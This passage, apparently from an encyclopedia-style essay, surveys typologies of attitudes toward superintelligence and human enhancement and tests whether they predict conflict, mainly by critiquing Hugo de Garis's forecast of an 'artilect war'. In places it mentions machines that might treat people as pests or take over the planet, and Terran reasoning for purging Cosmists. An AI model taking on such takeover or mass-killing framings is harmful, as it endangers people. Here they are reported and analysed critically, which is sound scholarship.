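# Typologies of attitudes toward building superhuman intelligence and their use in predicting conflict

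## The question and the terms used to sort answers to it

Typologies of attitudes toward building superhuman intelligence are schemes that sort people, or the positions they hold, on whether people should build minds greater than human ones, become such minds themselves, or do neither. Writers have proposed such schemes since the late 1980s, and some have also predicted political struggle or bloodshed between the groups they named. The starkest forecast came from Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher who expected a war between supporters and opponents of superhuman machines to kill billions of people. Whether the groups exist outside the schemes and whether knowing about them helps anyone foresee conflict are separate questions, and the answers to both depend on how the terms are defined.

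### Superintelligence and its thresholds

A superintelligence is an artificial mind far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this definition in his late-1990s essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which described an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people "in practically every field", including science, social skills and wisdom. Bostrom left open what such an intellect would be made of, so a sufficiently enhanced person might also qualify. Restricting the term to artificial minds keeps building a superintelligence and becoming one as separate answers.

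Where the threshold lies matters just as much, because it changes who counts as an opponent. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter of October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed in September 2026 by Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, sets a much lower threshold. It would outlaw any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, along with any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system could meet the "match" test without beating the best human at anything, so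 someone who signed the open letter could consistently oppose the bill.

Since 29 September 2026, "superintelligence" has also had a very broad official meaning in the United States. President Trump signed an order that day telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", though existing legal definitions stayed the same, as Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?* (2026). In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) quoted the order's definition, which includes whatever the US Code already counts as artificial intelligence, meaning any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that humans have set, such as a program that recommends films. California's governor responded with an order keeping the old term in state agencies, and Giella found both terms side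 by side on federal websites. An American who told a pollster in December 2026 that superintelligence should go ahead may have had a chatbot in mind, so researchers can't safely compare that answer with one from 2024 unless the pollster defined the term both times.

### Transhumanism and bioconservatism

A related argument is about changing people. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to exceed the biological limits of human bodies and minds. Bioconservatism is the view that nobody should use technology to change human nature fundamentally. In *Transhumanist Values* (2005), Bostrom described transhumanists as striving to overcome human limitations and weaknesses. In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), Bostrom wrote that they want enhancement to be widely available, with individuals deciding which technologies to use on themselves and parents normally deciding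 for their future children. Bostrom counted Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama among the bioconservatives. Kass's unease seemed to Bostrom to have religious roots, while Fukuyama argues on secular grounds. Bostrom took bioconservatives to share a fear that enhancement would undermine human dignity and a readiness to ban large parts of it worldwide. This description deserves some caution, because Bostrom was on the transhumanist side and conceded that the two-way division was crude.

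Calling someone a transhumanist or a bioconservative does not establish what they think about superintelligence. Bostrom, in *What is transhumanism*, listed superintelligent machines and space colonisation among the movement's themes, so a transhumanist may well want to build such machines as well as become superhuman. A bioconservative may object to editing embryos but not to building a superintelligent computer. Some writers nevertheless place views on both human enhancement and superintelligence on a single political axis, from "up-wing" (technological transcendence) to "down-wing" (ecological or human limits).

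### What a typology is for

Collier, LaPorte and Seawright (2012), in *Putting Typologies to Work*, define typologies as "organized systems of types". They recommend splitting one overarching concept into two or more dimensions and crossing them to make a grid in which each cell is a type. One of their examples sorts the rewards that parties hand out at elections by whether the recipient is inclined to vote and whether the recipient favours the party. The four resulting types are rewarding loyalists, buying turnout, buying votes, and "double persuasion" of people inclined to do neither.

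A writer may use a typology to describe, explain or predict, and success at one is no evidence of success at another. Describing means saying which positions exist and how they differ, while explaining means saying why people hold them. In what Collier and colleagues call an explanatory typology, the rows and columns are suspected causes and the cells are the outcomes. For example, a grid could cross religious belief with work in the technology industry and have attitudes to superintelligence in its cells. Predicting means using a person's type to forecast their later behaviour, so the outcome has to lie outside the grid. Collier and colleagues point to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who sorted regimes into types and then argued that some paths through those types led to less stable democracies than others.

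A typology can help forecast conflict only if it defines its types separately from the behavior it is used to predict. If a writer counts as "opponents" only people who would take up arms to stop superintelligence, the prediction that opponents will take up arms is true by definition, and readers learn nothing from it.

Elman (2005), in *Explanatory Typologies in Qualitative Studies of International Politics*, warned of two further hazards. The first is reification, which means treating a label as though it were a real thing. The second is relabelling anomalies, which means giving a new name to a case that doesn't fit instead of counting it against the scheme. Both mistakes are easy to make in this field because it has so many vivid names.

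### Testing the three answers

By standard norms, a good typology places every case in exactly one category. Collier and colleagues show that famous typologies break these norms. Albert Hirschman's "exit, voice, and loyalty" names three responses to an organisation's decline, but they overlap, as Hirschman later pointed out, because a person can complain while leaving or while staying. Asking separately whether the person leaves and whether the person complains removes the overlap. Gabriel Almond's 1956 list of political systems has a different fault, because it sorts some countries by region, as Anglo-American or Continental European, and others by economy or form of rule, as preindustrial or totalitarian.

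There is also a practical test. Two coders who work separately from the same written rules should put the same person in the same type. Raw agreement flatters a scheme, since coders sometimes agree by luck, so researchers often report a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders sort 100 people into builders, becomers and refusers. Each coder uses the labels for 60, 20 and 20 people, and they agree on 70. The agreement expected by chance is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or about 0.46, which means the coders achieved less than half of the possible improvement over chance.

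Coders could classify the same respondent differently. A hypothetical respondent might want brain implants that would take her memory and reasoning well past the human range, oppose any superintelligence that acts on its own, and support a national AI programme because she does not want her country to fall behind. These views are consistent, since the programme might produce only limited tools under human control. But a coder who gives most weight to the implants will file her under "become", and one who gives most weight to her opposition to autonomous machines will file her under "refuse". Her support for the national programme, on a quick reading, could also place her under "build".

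Hirschman's cure helps up to a point. If building and becoming are separate questions, the three answers occupy three cells of a grid that has four:

| | Favours radical enhancement | Opposes radical enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Favours building superintelligence | Build and become | Build only |
| Opposes building superintelligence | Become only | Refuse both |

The respondent now falls under "become only", and the transhumanist who wants both also has a cell. But the grid doesn't record her views on the national programme, and it has no cell for people with no opinion or for the signatories of the open letter, whose answer on building is "not yet". One more yes-or-no question would double the number of cells to eight. Ten questions in all would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells, about as many as an ordinary opinion poll has respondents, so the scheme would no longer be a useful summary. Statistical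 clustering, which groups respondents by the similarity of their answers, can suggest a smaller number of types, but those types still depend on which questions were asked.

A typology has to leave out some of a respondent's views, and which ones it can omit depends on its purpose. For example, her view of autonomous machines probably matters most if she must vote on a ban, but her wish to keep up with a rival country might matter most if that country pulls ahead.

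### Types and camps

People can belong to a type without knowing it. A camp is a type whose members recognise one another and act together, and it is camps that campaign or fight.

Bostrom drew on this difference in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*. George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi had argued that inheritable genetic modification could produce a new species, that the new and old species might each try to kill or enslave the other, and that the law should therefore treat such modification as a crime against humanity. Bostrom replied that nothing in principle stops the tallest nine tenths of a population from banding together to kill or enslave the shortest tenth, yet this does not happen. A well-organised society holds together even though it contains many possible coalitions of that sort. Bostrom also expected a continuum of differently modified people, overlapping with the unmodified,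 which would leave no clear boundary between opposing sides.

The comparison is fair, but height is an easy case because hardly anyone organises around it, whereas opinions about superintelligence have already led to petitions and draft laws. The comparison does mean that anyone who forecasts a fight between types has to explain what would turn those types into camps. Bostrom also treated separately the case of a being, or a small group of beings, capable enough to take over the planet. Ordinary laws and institutions might offer little protection in that case.

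The 2025 open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence drew support from people who share that position but don't belong to the same camp. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists among its backers Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist. The Future of Life Institute has since counted 71,390 signatures. Signing the letter doesn't commit any of the three men to campaign or vote with the others on anything else.

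### Five levels of conflict

"Conflict" can mean any of five things, which differ in who takes part and what they do.

1. Public dispute: people argue in speech and print. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was taking part in one when he urged leaders not to allow the "handover" of society to AI.
2. Organised political contest: parties, companies, campaign groups and officials use votes, money, lawsuits and legislation. The Sanders and Casar bill, under which violators could face up to 20 years in prison, belongs here.
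3. Violence by individuals or small groups: a lone attacker or a handful of people attack persons or property.
4. Civil war: a government and an organised armed opponent fight a sustained war inside one state.
5. War between states: the armed forces of two or more governments fight each other.

This list is a small typology, and it is imperfect because a riot by a large crowd falls somewhere between small-group violence and civil war. In *Priority Themes for Research on Collective Violence*, Beissinger and Kalyvas name riots, pogroms, forced expulsions and genocides among the forms of collective violence. They also report broad agreement among scholars that no single explanation fits all the forms.

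*Ethnic and Nationalist Violence* (Brubaker and Laitin, 1998), a review of research on ethnic conflict, argues that violence is a form of conflict with its own dynamics, rather than a level that a dispute reaches once it becomes intense enough. Brubaker and Laitin knew of no strong evidence that more conflict, measured independently of violence, leads to more violence. They added that ethnic violence is rare compared with the number of places where it could have occurred, which scholars obscure when they study only the places where it did. Beissinger and Kalyvas describe the same problem in research on civil war. Popular grievances look like causes in accounts of wars that broke out, but much of their apparent effect disappears once researchers correct for that selection; rough terrain and easily looted resources were better predictors. All this work is a quarter of a century old and concerns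 ethnic groups and rebels, so its findings apply to disputes about AI only by analogy, but the logical problem with studying only violent cases applies to any kind of conflict.

A forecast of conflict at one level is not evidence for conflict at another. Even when one kind of conflict grows out of another, each step has its own probability. Suppose that organised contest over superintelligence is certain, that it has a one in ten chance of leading to repeated attacks by small groups, and that such attacks have a one in ten chance of growing into civil war. The chance of civil war by that route is then one in a hundred, even though the contest itself is certain. War between states need not follow this route. Two governments could fight over which of them builds a superintelligence first even if their populations hold much the same mix of opinions.

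Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the types are camps and whether the camps will fight. The typologists' arguments can show that a position is coherent, but not that many people hold it. Surveys can measure how many people do, and whether their other opinions correlate with it. Records of who signs, funds and votes with whom are better evidence of camps, because they show people acting together. Records of protests, threats and attacks are evidence about violence by individuals and small groups. Formal models of rivalry between states identify conditions under which a government would gain by attacking, but not how likely those conditions are. Past attempts to forecast violence from group divisions supply a base rate, which is how often divisions of a given kind have led to violence.

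## De Garis's three camps and his forecast of war

Hugo de Garis spent most of the 1990s at a laboratory in Japan, trying to build an artificial brain out of small neural networks that he evolved by trial and error on special hardware. During the same years he told journalists that work like his would probably lead to a war over whether to continue it. His forecast rests on a typology of three camps. Cosmists would build artilects, his word (from "artificial intellect") for machines vastly more intelligent than people. Terrans would forbid artilects, and Cyborgists would become artilects themselves by adding machinery to their brains. Because de Garis defines the camps by what they want done about artilects, without reference to killing, his forecast of war is a prediction that could turn out wrong.

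### How the forecast changed

The earliest versions of the typology had two camps and no death toll. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, de Garis (1989) told AI researchers that twenty-first-century politics would probably centre on which species should dominate the planet, and he called for a world conference on the subject. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, an essay for philosophers written in May 1989, de Garis (1990) set "Cosmists", who would let artilects evolve as they wished, against "Terras". He compared the two camps to the capitalist and communist factions of the day and expected a bitter conflict on a planetary and military scale. As a way to avoid it, he suggested that Cosmist scientists could move to a distant planet, build their artilects there and suffer the consequences alone, but he noted that the artilects might come back.

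By 1997 de Garis had made the move into space part of his account of how war would start. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, summarised a magazine interview with him for the mailing list of the extropians, a transhumanist group. In this account, Cosmists would take refuge in space, Terrans would pursue them there to destroy them, and the Cosmists would have to arm themselves quickly. Finney contrasted this with the view of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who also imagined AIs in space but expected them to leave Earth alone for some time.

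Two years later, in a post to the same list titled *Artilects & stuff*, den Otter (1999) quoted de Garis as saying that a war killing billions was "almost inevitable" before 2100. Readers could apparently sign up online for a Cosmist team or a Terran team, and den Otter suspected that de Garis headed both. "Guess I am a Terran then", den Otter wrote, but worried that this sounded a bit Luddite. One post proves little, but it is an early example of someone in transhumanist circles who did not want artilects built.

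The most detailed story is in *The Artilect War*, a book manuscript (de Garis, 2001). A series of accidents turns the public against intelligent machines, and the United Nations tries to ban any that exceed a safe level. Some countries hold out (he thought Japan might, because its living standards would depend on robots), but eventually every government adopts Terran policies. The Cosmists, who include some of the richest and cleverest people alive, form a secret society. Several hundred members, posing as a mining company or a religious order, settle on an asteroid to develop artilects and weapons. When the Terrans find out and threaten to destroy the colony, the Cosmists reveal a weapon, perhaps a plague of microscopic machines, and war follows.

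De Garis published the book in 2005. *The Artilect War*, his 2008 conference paper with the same title, gives a short version without the asteroid, in which the Terrans seize a world government and start killing Cosmists on Earth. The paper also gives the third camp its own section and calls its members Cyborgs. The later name, Cyborgist, usefully distinguishes people who want to merge with machines from people who already have.

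The route to war changed a good deal, but the outcome stayed the same. De Garis offered the asteroid story as one sample scenario, invited readers to invent better ones, and said the details didn't matter much because most routes would end in a major war. Someone can be confident of an outcome without knowing the route. An insurer can predict roughly how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones, because it has records of past fires. Nobody has records of past artilect disputes, so De Garis's confidence has to come from how strongly the camps would feel and how well armed they would be.

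### What each camp wants

De Garis describes Cosmists as impressed by the scale of the universe. A human life lasts about 80 years, while the universe is billions of years old and contains a trillion trillion stars, and Cosmists want minds capable of exploring it. Most of them reject traditional religion but still have religious feelings, which building godlike machines would satisfy. They regard humanity as a step towards a higher form of being. De Garis adds that people are too curious to hold back, that the robot industry will be too big to stop, and that neither the American nor the Chinese defence ministry can risk letting the other get ahead in intelligent soldier robots.

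Curiosity, industry and military rivalry are reasons to expect people to build artilects, but they don't show that anyone should. An official who pays for soldier robots because a rival is doing so may find the Cosmist religion absurd, and might welcome a treaty that stopped both sides. De Garis nevertheless expects Cosmism to be "an entrenched philosophy" in defence departments. He thus counts everyone who helps to build artilects as a Cosmist, which makes the camp look much larger and better armed than the group who share its creed.

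The main Terran argument is survival. Artilects might come to see people as pests, and people would have no defence. De Garis thought that engineers could only build such complex machines by evolving them, which means mutating a design, testing it and keeping what works. Nobody could then predict how the result would behave. Terrans are also repulsed by the idea that their children might become something alien, and they think Cosmists are selfish to gamble with other people's lives. They believe they have to act before artilects exist, because humans will lose any war after that.

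This last belief leads de Garis's Terrans to conclude that killing a few million Cosmists is better than losing billions of people. Suppose a purge would kill 5 million people in a world of 8 billion. Counting only lives, the purge would be the better choice if it removed a risk of extinction greater than 5 million / 8 billion, or about 1 in 1,600. But de Garis also predicts that the purge will set off a war that kills billions. If the war kills 4 billion, the purge would be the better choice only if extinction were otherwise more than 50% likely. A Terran leader who believed the whole forecast would have a strong reason to look for another plan.

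De Garis argued that humanity has a better chance of surviving a war among humans than an attack by artilects, and a Terran who cares about future generations would accept heavier losses than one who counts only people now alive. However, he thought that the wish to build artilects would survive a Terran victory, and that there might be several such wars until the Cosmists won. If so, a Terran first strike would only delay the artilects.

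Cyborgists want to experience greater intelligence themselves instead of watching machines acquire it. Some also hope to prevent the conflict, since there would be no Terrans if everyone became an artilect. The Terrans would still reject them and count them as Cosmists, because even a small implant could hold so much computing power. De Garis estimates that the brain handles 10¹⁶ bits per second (10¹¹ neurons, each with 10⁴ connections, each carrying about 10 bits per second). He gives a handheld artilect that stores one bit on each atom a rate of 10⁴⁰ bits per second. An implant with a trillionth of that rate would still be a trillion times faster than the brain. Terrans would see its owner as an artilect that looked human, and would be more frightened because they couldn't tell such artilects from humans by looking.

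These figures measure processing speed, which de Garis accepts is not the same as intelligence. They also describe the end of a process that might take a long time. He conceded in the 2001 draft that there could be a transition period in which a cyborg's human and machine parts contributed about equally, and that a separate category would be useful for it. One of his reasons for grouping cyborgs with the Cosmists was to limit the scenario to two sides. A Terran whose sister has a modest memory implant may not think of her as an artilect, and if enough people have implants like hers, it is hard to see where the purge would start.

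### From debate to war in seven steps

De Garis describes the path to war in ten stages, the first four mostly about brain science and industry. His argument reduces to seven steps, some much better supported than others.

1. Machines become visibly smarter every year. De Garis had evidence that hardware was improving, from four decades of Moore's law (the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two). The claim that better hardware would lead to intelligent machines was an assertion when he made it, but events have since borne it out.
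2. The debate spreads from specialists to the public. This was largely an assertion, although he could point to roughly even votes among his lecture audiences. Petitions and draft laws now provide real evidence for it.
3. Political parties form around the Cosmist, Terran and Cyborgist positions. This rests on an analogy with capitalism and communism.
4. Opponents assassinate the heads of AI companies and sabotage robot factories. De Garis asserted this, and a few actual attacks since 2025 lend it some support.
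5. Terrans strike first, because waiting would be fatal. They take over a world government in a coup and begin to exterminate the Cosmists and Cyborgists. Both the motive and the existence of a world government are assertions.
6. The Cosmists have seen this coming and are ready with their own weapons. This too is an assertion.
7. Billions of people die. De Garis bases this on a graph of deaths in past wars, which is evidence, though there isn't much of it.

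De Garis used the analogy in step 3 from the start. In his view, the question of who should own capital divided the world in the twentieth century, and the question of who should be the dominant species will divide it in the twenty-first. The analogy gives some support to steps 3 and 4, because the dispute over capital shows that an abstract question can give rise to mass parties and hostile blocs. But the capitalist and communist superpowers never fought the all-out war that both prepared for, although they fought through allies in wars that killed millions and came close to disaster more than once. If anything, then, the analogy weakens the forecast at step 7.

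Another problem is that people may not belong firmly to one of these parties. In the 2001 draft, de Garis called himself publicly Terran and privately Cosmist, and supposed that nearly everyone is partly both. He was still torn in a 2026 interview, according to Lifeboat Foundation's summary, *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* De Garis took this ambivalence as a sign of how divisive the issue would be. I think it more naturally suggests the opposite, since people drawn to both positions have a reason to look for a compromise.

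The whole sequence can be unlikely even if each step is likely. Assuming step 1, if each of the other six steps has a 0.7 chance of happening once the steps before it have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.7⁶, or about 0.12. With 0.9 for each step it is 0.53, and with 0.5 it is under 0.02. For the war to be 95% likely by this route, each of the six steps would need a probability above 99%.

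This calculation is easy to abuse, because anyone can make a forecast look unlikely by splitting it into more steps and giving each the same odds. The later steps may also be quite likely once the earlier ones have happened. A coup, for example, is easier to imagine in a society where Terrans are already assassinating executives. And the 0.12 applies to a single route to war, whereas de Garis believed there were many. Three routes with that probability would give a total of about 0.31 if they were independent, but his aren't, because they would all fail if two armed camps willing to kill on a huge scale never formed.

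### The death toll

De Garis obtained his "gigadeath" figure by extending a graph of deaths in major wars, with 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. He gave no formula, but it is easy to supply one. From 1815 to 1918 the toll rises 20 times in 103 years. Starting from 75 million in 1945 and continuing at that rate until 2080 gives:

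75 million × 20^(135/103) ≈ 3.8 billion

The Napoleonic figure is too low, however. Common estimates that include civilians run from about 3.5 million to 6 million. With 4 million, the growth is only 5 times in 103 years, and the projection for 2080 falls to about 0.6 billion. The choice of end point matters just as much:

| Wars used to set the growth rate | Growth | Projected deaths in 2080 |
|---|---|---|
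| Napoleonic (1 million) to First World War | 20 times in 103 years | 3.8 billion |
| Napoleonic (4 million) to First World War | 5 times in 103 years | 0.6 billion |
| Napoleonic (1 million) to Second World War | 75 times in 130 years | 6.6 billion |
| Napoleonic (4 million) to Second World War | 19 times in 130 years | 1.6 billion |
| First World War to Second World War | 3.75 times in 27 years | 56 billion |

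The figure in the last row is more than five times the number of people likely to be alive in 2080. The method gives anything from 0.6 billion to 56 billion, depending on which of three points one uses, so it is not very informative. The graph also omits China's Taiping civil war of 1850–64, which probably killed at least 20 million people. Including it would remove most of the rise between 1864 and 1918.

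A better approach is to look at all wars instead of the most famous ones. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A few wars are far deadlier than the rest, so a cluster of terrible wars can occur by chance. Clauset found that a model with no trend could account for both the violence of 1914–45 and the relative peace that followed. The peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a statistically significant change.

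The same model gives a median wait of roughly 1,300 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, with very wide uncertainty. At a constant rate, that is about a 5% chance per century, which is alarming but far from "almost inevitable". The comparison is rough because Clauset counted only battle deaths, while de Garis's totals include civilians.

*Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020), by Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Nygård, disputes the absence of a trend. Clauset had concentrated on the largest wars, but they modelled the full range of sizes and found that the distribution most likely shifted towards less deadly wars around 1950. The disagreement is about whether wars have become less severe or stayed the same, and neither position supports de Garis's forecast, which relies on wars becoming more severe.

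His conclusion about the death toll could still be right for a different reason. Weapons of the late twenty-first century may well be able to kill billions of people, so an all-out war could kill that many whatever the historical trend. But that doesn't make such a war more likely, or make artilects its cause.

### Objections and replies

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to keep up with machines by merging with them. If everybody did this, the division between Cosmists and Terrans would disappear. Kurzweil and de Garis discussed the future of artilects on a BBC programme, with Kurzweil as the optimist, and several of de Garis's correspondents suggested merging as a way out. De Garis replied that merging would work only if all of humanity changed at the same rate. He said this won't happen because many people will refuse and poor countries will be slower to afford it. This is a good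 reply to the claim that merging will leave no Terrans, but a weaker argument for war, since societies already contain people who adopt technologies at very different rates. De Garis found this scenario "harder to judge" than most of the others.

Another correspondent asked whether artilects might develop too fast for anyone to fight over them. De Garis said this objection made him think more than any other, and he largely accepted it. The answer depended on what he called the "climbing time", the period between the first signs of real machine intelligence and its explosive growth. If that lasted only a few years, there would be no debate and no artilect war, except perhaps one between artilects and humans. He thought the public and governments would need 5 to 10 years to react, but he expected the climb to take decades because scientists would first have to work out how the brain functions.

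That reason has not held up well. Companies built today's AI systems by training large networks on enormous amounts of data, without a detailed understanding of the brain. Progress might still be slow for other reasons, and de Garis's forecast now depends on one of them, because machines would have to improve quickly enough to terrify people but slowly enough to give them time to raise armies.

Others doubted that the camps would be so hostile. One correspondent, who identified with the extropians and the Cosmists, proposed treating artilects with the same respect as humans. De Garis called this naive, because Terrans could never be certain that artilects would return the respect. Abbott (2012), in *Transhumanism's Dark Side*, quotes the transhumanist Giulio Prisco, who was confident that Cosmists would not start a war because education and civilisation are making people gentler. This slightly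 misses de Garis's point, since in his scenario the Terrans attack. But if Prisco is right about people in general, his argument should apply to Terrans too.

In his 2001 draft, de Garis considered eight ways of avoiding catastrophe and judged none of them likely. In one, the Terrans quickly kill all the Cosmists. In three others, Cosmism dies out, everyone becomes a cyborg, or the artilects ignore humanity and leave. The remaining four begin with the Cosmists escaping into deep space. The list does not include a negotiated settlement, such as a treaty that permits useful machines below some limit and lets each side inspect the other. Elsewhere in the draft he considered a ban, but he expected Cosmists to evade it, perhaps by working in their own basements. Whether a ban could work depends heavily on how much equipment an artilect requires. If building one takes a large, conspicuous facility,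 secret work in basements would be much less of a concern.

In *Hugo de Garis*, an admiring profile from about 2001, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought another world war unlikely, and expected that if one came it would be about religion, money and national pride. He expected the dispute over AI to be a huge part of public debate, but mixed up with all the familiar disputes.

A war that kills billions needs two sides with comparable arsenals, and at present those arsenals belong to states. De Garis knew this, and he gets around it differently in each version of his story. In the 2001 version, the Cosmists build a secret arsenal on an asteroid. In the 2008 version, the Terrans capture a world government, which de Garis thought likely to exist by mid-century, and the Cosmists somehow have a military of their own. Yet he also expected the American and Chinese defence departments to side with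 the Cosmists, because the two countries are rivals. If they do, the Terrans have no army to strike with, and the likelier war is between two governments that both want artilects.

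## Classifications that grew out of transhumanism

De Garis asked mainly about machines and dealt later with the complication of people who wanted to merge with them. Another line of typologies, most of them by transhumanists, starts from the question of whether people should use technology to remake themselves. These writers have usually predicted that a division over human enhancement would replace the political divide between left and right or cut across it.

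### Up-wingers and a third axis

The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, later known as FM-2030, published *Up-Wingers* in 1973. Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, quotes his central claim, that up-wingers "accept no human predicament as permanent". FM-2030 classed conservatives, liberals and left-wing radicals as "down" because they all tried to improve life within limits that he wanted to abolish. In a 1981 article, partly preserved in Gizmodo's *Up-Wing Priorities (1981)*, he predicted, "Around 2010 the world will be at a new orbit in history."

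FM-2030's classification defines one type, the up-wingers, and groups everyone else as down-wingers. A Catholic bishop, a trade unionist and a Greenpeace activist would all be down-wingers. They may have little in common except that FM-2030 disagreed with them, so there is no reason to expect them to act together.

*Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* (2002), by the sociologist James Hughes, adds a third axis, biopolitics, to the economic and cultural axes of twentieth-century politics. The economic axis covers welfare, unions and taxes, and the cultural axis covers religion, nation, sex and civil liberties. In Hughes's account, someone's view of taxes is a good guide to their view of unions but a poor guide to their view of religion. The two axes produce four positions: social democrats are progressive on both, the New Right is conservative on both, libertarians are progressive only on culture,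 and populists are progressive only on economics. The biopolitical axis runs from transhumanists to "bio-Luddites" and doubles the number of positions to eight. Transhumanists welcome technologies for genetic choice and longer lives, and would give rights to any intelligent person, human or not. Bio-Luddites reject these technologies and reserve citizenship for humans. Hughes developed the scheme in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004).

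A third, biopolitical axis is useful only if the economic and cultural axes don't already predict where people fall on it. If researchers scored a sample of voters on all three axes, they could calculate R², the share of the variation in biopolitical scores that the economic and cultural scores explain together. The third axis adds the remaining share, 1 − R², so it would be close to redundant if R² were 0.9.

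Hughes had no such figure in 2002, but he could point to some striking alliances. The activist Jeremy Rifkin collected signatures from more than a hundred bioethicists and progressives for a petition that implicitly supported a Republican bill to criminalise research using embryos. Utne Reader's *The Next Digital Divide* presents alliances like this one as a sign that biopolitics could completely reshape politics. However, Hughes also reported that many of the signatories did not know they were endorsing criminal penalties, which makes the petition weak evidence of a new political axis.

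Nick Bostrom's list of bioconservatives is evidence that opposition to enhancement crossed party lines. It includes Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council, but also Jeremy Rifkin and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. Bostrom distinguished transhumanists from bioconservatives but did not forecast a political realignment. He considered war a less realistic concern than discrimination and stigma, which could work against modified people or in their favour.

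The transhumanists were politically mixed too, including on economics. *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes 2002) cites a poll of the extropians' mailing list in which 56% of respondents called themselves libertarians or anarchists. By 2009 Hughes was citing polls of transhumanists in general that put 40–50% on the left and only a quarter on the economic right. The polls covered different groups, so they don't prove that anyone changed their mind.

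Hughes compared biopolitics in 2002 with socialism in 1864, when Marx helped to found the International Workingmen's Association. In both cases, activists had defined the opposing sides, but mass parties had not yet formed. He later grew more worried, warning in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, that "the prospects for violent confrontation are rising", because religious and secular people on the left and the right all believed that humanity's future was at stake. High stakes give people a motive for violence but are little help in predicting how often anyone acts on it.

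### Up and Down as rival wings

The sociologist Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipińska revived FM-2030's vocabulary in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). Fuller explained the scheme in a Breakthrough Institute interview, *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One*. He saw the left as an uneasy alliance of technocrats and communitarians, and the right as one of libertarians and traditionalists. In his "90-degree revolution", technocrats join libertarians to form the Up wing, while communitarians join traditionalists to form the Down wing.

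The wings differ in their attitude to risk. Precautionary people see a risk as a threat and worry about irreversible losses, while proactionary people see it as an opportunity and think about compensating anyone who gets hurt. Compensation makes sense for genetically modified crops, which Fuller used as an example, but it is hard to apply to superintelligence, because nobody would be left to compensate if a machine killed everyone. Someone could therefore be proactionary about gene editing and precautionary about superintelligence without contradiction, and would have no single place on Fuller's axis.

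Fuller's evidence that the revolution had begun was thin. He pointed to a magazine article about the Pope's environmentalism and to the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours technological answers to environmental problems. He thought the institute could bring technocrats and libertarians together. He conceded that getting elites to agree on an up-wing manifesto is much easier than winning elections with one.

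The political scientist Dan Zimmer, in *A New Political Compass*, gives Up and Down a different basis. He traces both to cybernetics, a mid-twentieth-century science that described brains, machines and ecosystems in the same terms. Some of its heirs concluded that life is essentially information processing, which could continue outside biology and beyond Earth. Others concluded that it is a web of interdependent systems that humans should stop disturbing. Zimmer thinks that both groups have moved their political allegiance "from Man to Life", whereas left and right still aim at human flourishing. His scale has seven steps:

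| Step | Aim | Zimmer's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Far Up | Technological transcendence as soon as possible, whatever the human cost | Effective accelerationism, some leading AI researchers |
| Up | Overcome biological limits on thought and lifespan | Mainstream transhumanism, the Future of Life Institute |
| Centre Up | Use technology selectively, and intervene more in the Earth's systems | The Breakthrough Institute |
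| Centre | Treat the wellbeing of people, animals and ecosystems as one | The Planetary Health Alliance |
| Centre Down | Use technology selectively, and disturb the Earth's systems less | The Berggruen Institute |
| Down | Give up economic growth and some technologies | Degrowth-oriented green parties |
| Far Down | Reduce human power over nature almost to nothing | The Dark Mountain Project, the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement |

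The scale covers far fewer people than it seems to, because it includes only those who have changed their allegiance. Most voters presumably still put human beings first, so they have no place on it. Neither does Steve Bannon, although Zimmer quotes his complaint that technology billionaires care nothing for the human being. Thomas, who is on the Down side himself, notes that people with Down views don't usually call themselves "down". If he is right, the Down wing is a type of person but not yet a group that people identify with.

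Some people also seem to belong at both ends. Zimmer illustrates the Down wing with James Lovelock, who proposed that living things keep the Earth habitable and described no longer being loyal to humanity alone. But in his last book, *Novacene* (2019), Lovelock welcomed electronic beings far more intelligent than people as the next stage of life on Earth.

Zimmer fears that the two extremes have already laid the groundwork for justifying mass death on a scale beyond the genocides of the twentieth century, since both can regard human extinction as a service to Life. He hopes that people near the middle will form coalitions against them. Someone who doesn't mind extinction has one less reason to object to mass killing, but may not want to kill anyone or be able to. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, for example, only asks people to stop having children.

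### Enhancing people and building minds

Crossing views on enhancement with views on building superintelligence gave four combinations, and at least three of them have well-known holders.

Natasha Vita-More, an artist and a leading extropian, supported both. In 2001, as Hughes recounts, she announced a Progress Action Coalition to defend genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI against their opponents.

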